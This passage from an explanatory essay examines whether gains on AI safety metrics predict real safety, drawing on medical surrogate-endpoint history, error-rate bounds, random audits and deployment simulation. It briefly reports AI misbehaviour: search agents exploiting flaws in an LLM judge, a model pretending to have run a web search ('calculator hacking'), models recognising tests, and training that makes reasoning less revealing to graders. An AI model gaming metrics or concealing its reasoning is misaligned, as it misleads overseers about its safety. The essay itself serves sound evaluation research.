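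There is reason to doubt the assumption in a sweep, because agents search for high scores and may find flaws in the metric that researchers would not think to include in a control. If one intervention in 500 exploits a flaw in the judge, as in the earlier example, a set of 50 controls would miss the flaw about 90 per cent of the time, but a sweep of 1,000 candidates would probably contain an exploit. Exploits may become more common as the search continues if the agents learn from earlier scores. The fitted normal curve does not solve this problem, because 50 controls are too few to show how often an error of four standard deviations occurs.

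A team could make the controls more realistic by giving some agents the same goal and leaderboard as the others, but allowing them only changes that cannot improve safety, such as changes of style. Their scores would show how much a determined search can gain from the metric's errors alone.

### Shifting the null hypothesis

The remaining approach does not need the distribution of b, only an upper limit B that holds for every candidate. Researchers then test the null hypothesis μ ≤ B instead of μ ≤ 0, which means subtracting B from each observed gain before they calculate the p-value. If their procedure keeps the false discovery rate for these shifted hypotheses within q, it also keeps the safety false discovery rate within q. The proof is short:

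1. If θ ≤ 0, then μ = θ + b ≤ B, so the shifted null hypothesis is true.
2. Every accepted intervention with θ ≤ 0 therefore counts as a false discovery in the shifted test. Let V_θ be the number of accepted interventions with θ ≤ 0, and V_B the number with μ ≤ B. Then V_θ ≤ V_B.
3. Divide both by the number of acceptances R and take averages: E[V_θ/R] ≤ E[V_B/R] ≤ q.

The same argument works for the familywise error rate and for e-values. It requires only that no intervention with θ ≤ 0 has a metric effect above B, so θ and μ do not need a common unit.

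The price is that real improvements with a metric effect of B or less become impossible to detect. Somewhat larger ones require more data, because only the excess over B counts as evidence. To have the same chance of passing at the same p-value threshold, a method needs (μ/(μ − B))² times as many requests. For B = 2 points:

| Metric effect μ (points) | Requests needed, relative to B = 0 |
|---|---|
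| 10 | 1.6 times |
| 6 | 2.3 times |
| 4 | 4 times |
| 3 | 9 times |
| 2 or less | no number is enough |

In the sweep with 150 metric-only methods, B would have to be at least 6 points. The 100 safer methods also had a metric effect of 6 points, so the shifted test could not distinguish them from the null, however many requests the team used.

Evidence for B has to cover the candidates that the sweep selects. If a team is confident that no intervention changes the judge's sensitivity or specificity by more than 3 points, B = 3 covers the judge's errors, though not those from the choice of requests. A record of past interventions may also help set the limit. Setting B to the largest error among the known-null interventions is riskier. Even if the candidates' errors follow the same distribution as the controls', each candidate has a 1 in 51 chance of having a larger error than all 50 controls.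 In a sweep of 1,000, about 20 candidates would do so, and their large errors would make them more likely to be selected.

When the limit fails for some candidates, the guarantee weakens to

safety false discovery rate ≤ q + E[share of accepted interventions with μ > B and θ ≤ 0].

This is the bound adapted earlier from *GenCAR*, with B in place of zero. Raising B shrinks the added term if few errors are that large, but it also removes more real improvements.

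A team that cannot agree on B can report the largest B at which a method would still pass. With 40,000 requests and a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 methods, the apologetic method's 6-point gain would pass for any B up to about 5 points. Readers can compare that figure with what they know about the judge. If a change of style alone has moved the judge's scores by 16 points, passing with a B of 5 gives little reason to believe that the method works.

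## Testing whether gains on the metric predict gains in safety

Researchers can also learn about systematic error by checking how well changes in the metric predicted changes in the outcome that matters across past interventions. Medical researchers have done this for decades with *surrogate endpoints*, measurements such as tumour size that stand in for outcomes such as survival. They often rely on these because a trial that waits for deaths can take many years. A safety metric plays the same role in a sweep.

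### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart-attack survivors who have frequent premature heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress these extra beats, so doctors had reason to hope the drugs would save lives.

The trial that tested this idea first selected patients who responded to the drugs. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), researchers gave encainide, flecainide or moricizine to 2,309 patients with at least six premature beats an hour. One of the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 patients, or 75 per cent. The researchers then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo, so everyone in the main trial had already improved on the surrogate.

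After following patients for an average of ten months, the researchers stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial because too many patients on the drugs were dying. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs (8.3 per cent) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). The drugs also increased the events they were meant to prevent. In the preliminary count, 33 of 730 patients on the drugs died of an arrhythmia or survived a cardiac arrest, compared with 9 of 725 on placebo.

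In the notation used here, μ was positive and θ was negative. No correction for multiple testing would have exposed the problem, because the drugs really did suppress the extra beats.

### Prentice's criteria

In the same year, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a surrogate in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A measurement is a surrogate only if a valid test of whether a treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. If a safety metric met this definition, its p-values would be valid for θ as well as for μ.

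*Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating surrogates, breaks the definition into three conditions:

1. The surrogate predicts the true outcome.
2. For patients with the same surrogate history, the treatment they received makes no further difference to the outcome.
3. A treatment effect on the surrogate leads to an effect on the average outcome.

The second condition is the most demanding. In symbols, it is

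λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S),

where λ is the rate at which the outcome occurs at time t, S is the surrogate's history up to then and Z is the treatment. The arrhythmia drugs cannot have met it. If premature beats had captured the drugs' whole effect, and fewer beats meant a lower risk, deaths would have fallen.

The apologetic method fails in the same way. Every baseline answer that the judge marks as a refusal really is one. The judge also marks 56 per cent of the apologetic model's answers as refusals, but only 50 per cent are, so about one in nine of the marked answers gives harmful help. The judge's mark therefore doesn't capture all of the method's effect on the answers.

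The guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited practical use. They are especially hard to check for AI products because, as Schultzberg points out, an offline test scores a model's outputs, while the outcome is usually something that happens to users, so there is no single unit on which to observe both.

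### Agreement across patients and across treatments

A surrogate can predict which patients will do well without predicting which treatments will help. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, illustrate this with breast cancer patients who receive drugs before surgery. Some have a *pathological complete response*, meaning no invasive cancer remains in the tissue surgeons remove. An analysis of 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients found that those with a complete response had later events, such as relapse or death, at less than half the rate of those without one (hazard ratio 0.44).

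In the same analysis, treatments that produced complete responses more often were hardly better at preventing relapse and death. Across trials, a straight-line relationship between the two effects explained 3 per cent of the variation in either one (R² = 0.03, 95 per cent confidence interval 0 to 0.25).

Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why the two kinds of agreement can differ. A treatment may affect survival directly, for example through toxicity. Patients with less aggressive disease may do well on both measures whatever treatment they receive. Doctors may also respond to the surrogate by giving stronger treatment after surgery to patients whose tumours did not disappear.

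A treatment's effect on a surrogate does sometimes predict its effect on the final outcome. In eight trials of drugs for HER2-positive breast cancer, with 21,480 patients, the effect on disease-free survival predicted the effect on overall survival with an R² of 0.85. Using disease-free survival as the endpoint might halve the time to a result, since it takes about 6 years for a fifth of patients to relapse or die, and about 13 for a fifth to die.

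An LLM judge that agrees with people on individual answers resembles a medical test that predicts how individual patients will do. Neither result shows that improving the score would improve the outcome. Comparisons between models have a similar limitation. If careful developers built models that both scored well on a benchmark and behaved well in use, the benchmark would rank existing models correctly, but a training method that raised the score would not necessarily make a model behave better.

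Schultzberg calls the necessary property *trial-level surrogacy*, meaning that effects on the metric predict effects on the outcome across interventions. He proves that Prentice's conditions do not guarantee it. In his counterexample, every intervention raises the score by 1 or 2 points and affects the outcome only through the score. The outcome always changes by exactly one point, improving in half of the interventions and worsening in the other half, so the size of the score gain does not predict whether an intervention helps.

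### From past interventions to a threshold

Schultzberg's method needs a record of past interventions with two measured effects each. One is the change in the offline score. The other is the change in the outcome, normally from an *A/B test*, which randomly gives users the old or the new version of a product. The quantity to estimate is

R² = Cov(μ, θ)² / (Var(μ) × Var(θ)),

where θ now stands for the effect on whatever outcome the team has chosen. This R² is the square of the correlation ρ that earlier calculations simply assumed. The two effects do not need a common unit.

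Sampling noise makes the relationship between effects on the metric and effects on safety look weaker than it is, because it adds to the variance of both measured effects. If the two measurements use separate data, their noise is unrelated and leaves the covariance unchanged on average. Subtracting the average squared standard error from each observed variance corrects for the noise.

The running case is a customer-support agent. The offline test judges whether its replies resolve customers' problems, and the outcome is the share of problems that stay resolved for seven days without a human taking over. In percentage points, the figures are:

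| | Offline score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Average true effect | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Variance of true effects | 4 | 0.09 |
| Squared standard error | 1 | 0.09 |
| Share of observed variance that is real | 4/5 = 0.8 | 0.09/0.18 = 0.5 |

The true R² is 0.6, but a team that ignores noise will observe an R² of about 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24 and may discard a useful metric.

The corrected figures also give a rule for new interventions. With an R² of 0.6, the covariance of the true effects is √(0.6 × 4 × 0.09), or 0.46. Dividing this by the observed variance of the score, 5, gives the slope for predicting the outcome from an observed score change X:

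predicted θ = 0.05 + 0.093 × (X − 0.5).

The actual effects vary around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.22 points. If they are normally distributed, the risk that θ is zero or negative is 10 per cent when the prediction is 1.28 standard deviations above zero, which is 0.28 points. The prediction reaches that level when X is 2.94 points. The team releases changes that score above 2.94, rejects those below −3.02, and sends the rest to an A/B test.

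This threshold is much stricter than statistical significance. A gain of 1.7 points with a standard error of 1 passes a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, but by the same formula it carries a 23 per cent risk of not improving the outcome. With unlimited test items, a gain of 0.5 points would pass any multiple-comparison procedure, and the risk would still be about 40 per cent. More items do help up to a point, because they lower the threshold from 2.94 towards about 2.2 points. A stronger relationship between the metric and the outcome helps more:

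| R² | Threshold at 10% risk (points) | Changes released | Released changes that do not improve the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 | 2.6% | 7.1% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 | 13.7% | 4.9% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 | 27.3% | 3.0% |

The last column is below 10 per cent because most released changes score well above the threshold, where the risk is lower. These figures assume that the team knows the variances and the covariance exactly. In simulations with an R² of 0.6 and a target of 5 per cent, a rule based on estimates from 200 past interventions exceeded the target 13 per cent of the time, and one based on 100 exceeded it 20 per cent of the time.

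Schultzberg also tried the method on data from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was the share of readers who clicked. Across 183 headline changes, the effects on both scores and clicks were measured precisely. Real differences rather than noise accounted for 93 per cent of the variance in score changes and 74 per cent of the variance in click changes, but the corrected R² was only 0.023. The resulting threshold was 134 points on a scale where the largest possible gain is 100, so the rule released none of the changes and sent them all to an A/B test.

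Clarity is an odd predictor of clicks, because a headline can attract readers by withholding information. So the result shows that the rule can detect an uninformative metric, but not that offline metrics are usually uninformative.

A better-matched metric did much better in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026), which tested offline predictions of user engagement with a conversational AI. The researchers fixed a calibrated combination of measures before seeing the outcomes. In a replication on separate users, it scored 81.1 per cent on F1, which penalises both missed effects and false alarms, and never predicted the wrong direction. The raw classifier scored 34.3 per cent and got the direction wrong 31 times. However, serious safety failures are rarely as frequent or as easy to count as engagement.

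### When past interventions mislead

The method assumes that the new intervention comes from the same population as the old ones, and this assumption can fail. When few treatments existed for advanced colorectal cancer, for example, a treatment's effect on the time before the disease progressed predicted its effect on survival with an R² of 0.98 across ten trials. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the R² was 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that newer treatments given after progression weakened the link.

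Evidence that a surrogate has failed can also be applied too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors extended the arrhythmia trial's result to heart conditions it had not studied, without direct evidence. The same problem arises in a sweep because AI agents search for new kinds of training method, and the highest scorers may be very different from methods tried before.

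Pooling different kinds of intervention can create a relationship that holds for none of them. Suppose that prompt changes lower both the metric and the outcome by 3 points on average, while new models raise both by 3 points. Within each kind, the two effects are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. If the data contain equal numbers of both kinds, each pooled variance is 10 and the covariance is 9, so R² is 0.81, although it is zero within each kind. Schultzberg recommends defining the kinds of intervention before estimating anything.

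Hidden groups are harder to handle because nobody knows where to divide the data. In one of his simulations, the metric was only weakly linked to the outcome for a fifth of interventions. The estimated R² was close to the true value for the whole mixture, but 26 per cent of released changes failed to improve the outcome, against a target of 10 per cent. A sweep could fail in the same way if a minority of methods exploit a flaw in the judge.

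A record that contains only interventions with good scores causes a different error. Suppose that both true effects have a variance of 1, both squared standard errors are 0.5 and the true R² is 0.6. If the team ran A/B tests only on changes with above-average scores, the observed variance of the scores falls from 1.5 to about 0.55. Subtracting 0.5 for noise leaves almost nothing, and the formula gives an impossible R² of about 2.4. The usual fix is to cap the estimate at 1, which makes the metric look perfect. A statistical correction exists, but it requires knowing how the team chose which changes to test. Sweeps are likely to produce such records because researchers naturally run expensive checks on the changes that score best.

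### Random audits

Once a team trusts the threshold, it stops measuring outcomes for changes that score above it. If large gains on the metric then stop improving the outcome, the remaining A/B tests may still look normal, because they cover only changes with middling scores. Schultzberg proves that those data are compatible with any failure rate among the released changes, from 0 to 100 per cent.

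His remedy is to A/B test a random fraction of the changes that would have gone straight to release and, if necessary, some rejected ones. The selection must be random so that the tested changes represent the rest. The test can run alongside the release, so it need not delay it.

He simulated a team that considers 150 changes per round. From the seventh round, each point of true metric gain beyond 2 points lowered the expected outcome by 0.08 points instead of raising it. Without audits, the team released about 19 changes per round, and 31 per cent of them did not improve the outcome, above the promised maximum of 10 per cent. Monitoring the ordinary A/B tests detected this shift in only 1.7 per cent of simulations. Auditing 40 per cent of releases detected it in 96 per cent, typically within three or four rounds, and cut the number of harmful releases after the shift from 59 to 23 per simulation.

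An alignment sweep could use the same idea by randomly selecting accepted methods for a more intensive safety evaluation, instead of checking only the top scorers.

### What could serve as the outcome

A support team can count resolved problems, but safety has no equally obvious outcome to count. Serious failures may be too rare to use. Suppose a method halves the rate of a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this in a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level, researchers would need about 3.7 million conversations with each version of the model. They would have to repeat this for many methods, and give users models that might be unsafe. Other failures are hidden, since people who have been deceived may not know there is anything to report.

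Researchers therefore have to measure the outcome with another proxy. The proxy's systematic error matters most when it resembles the metric's error. Suppose the metric's systematic error, b, varies as much as true safety, θ, and independently of it. The metric's true R² with safety is then 0.5, but if the proxy has exactly the same error, the estimated R² will be 1.

*Held-out benchmarks* require the fewest resources, so researchers can run them on every intervention, but choosing one is difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) compared several models on 33 alignment evaluations and found an average correlation of only 0.107 between evaluations. That is more than chance would produce, but low enough that an intervention could easily look good on one evaluation and bad on another.

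*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) tested 13 open models on the requests from five safety benchmarks and applied the scorers from all five to each set of responses. The choice of scorer caused more variation than the choice of requests. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate.

A benchmark also leaves out how people use the model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes multiplying each category's failure rate by how common such requests are in real use, because a 1 per cent failure rate matters more where requests are frequent. The software around a model can also change its behaviour. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), one set-up that divided tasks among several model calls caused one extra benchmark failure in every 14 cases. But the choice of set-up explained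 only 0.5 per cent of the overall variation in results, compared with 15.1 per cent for the choice of benchmark.

*Open-ended audits* can find failures that no benchmark tests for, but their results depend on what the auditing model tries, what it flags as bad behaviour, and how researchers combine the scores. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), for example, averages eight ratings from Petri, the audit tool used in Anthropic's sweep, with scores from two other tests.

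Reading the whole record of a task is still valuable, because a final score may not reveal unsafe steps. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a study in which web agents violated their safety policies in nearly 40 per cent of the tasks they completed successfully. But an audit that reliably detects bad behaviour in its own scenarios may still be a poor predictor of behaviour in deployment. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) sets out checks for whether a comparative safety score responds to the target behaviour rather than to noise, but stresses that passing them does not prove that the score reflects real-world safety.

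Incident records come closest to measuring actual harm. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, 56 per cent more than the year before, and passed that total before the end of 2025. This is far too few incidents to compare hundreds of training methods. Incidents also enter the database only if somebody notices and reports them, and a rising count may reflect wider use of AI as well as less safe models.

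### Safety tests and behaviour in deployment

Developers can also examine ordinary conversations with released models. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to compare OpenAI's safety tests with the behaviour of four successive GPT-5 models. The tests consisted of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. They checked whether the test result and the rate in deployment moved in the same direction for nine kinds of disallowed content across three changes of model.

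The tests were right in 16 of 27 cases. Where the rate in deployment changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they were right in 7 of 13. Three of those six misses were ties, in which no model failed any test on extremism.

The most relevant cases for a sweep are the ten in which the test showed an improvement. In three of them, the rate in deployment did not fall. The clearest was sexual content in the move from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, where failures on the test fell from 6.6 to 3.9 per cent while the rate in deployment rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies. Three in ten is a rough figure, since eight of the ten cases come from that release. These are also changes between whole models, which may differ from the effects of single training methods.

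Williams and colleagues had more success with *deployment simulation*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. This method correctly predicted the direction of change in 20 of the 27 cases, and in 12 of the 13 with large changes. It uses typical requests instead of deliberately difficult ones, and it makes the test harder for a model to recognise. Another model classified at least 98.9 per cent of conversations from each kind of traditional evaluation as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

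Deployment simulation doesn't require releasing the model, so it could be used to measure outcomes for a random sample of a sweep's interventions. Anthropic's audits of lower-ranked methods are a small step in that direction, but they covered only eight methods, far too few to estimate R².

Simulation has its own systematic errors. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would show calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. The actual rate was 35.2. On the researchers' main measure of accuracy, its forecasts were no better than assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which better engineering might reduce.

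Users may also change what they ask when the model changes, and a simulation based on old conversations cannot capture this. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that when they do, a comparison on fixed prompts can rank two models differently from a live A/B test, and it gives a condition under which the rankings must agree. Simulations also cannot reliably detect very rare failures, since one that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

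The deployment rates are also a model's judgments, not direct observations of harm. A GPT-5 model graded both the simulated and the real replies, so any consistent mistake in its grading affects both the forecast and the outcome, and makes the forecast look more accurate than it is. For deceptive behaviour, the grades often depend on the written reasoning of the model being graded, which training can make less revealing, as in Google's small training run. The measured rate could then fall in both simulation and deployment without the model becoming more honest.
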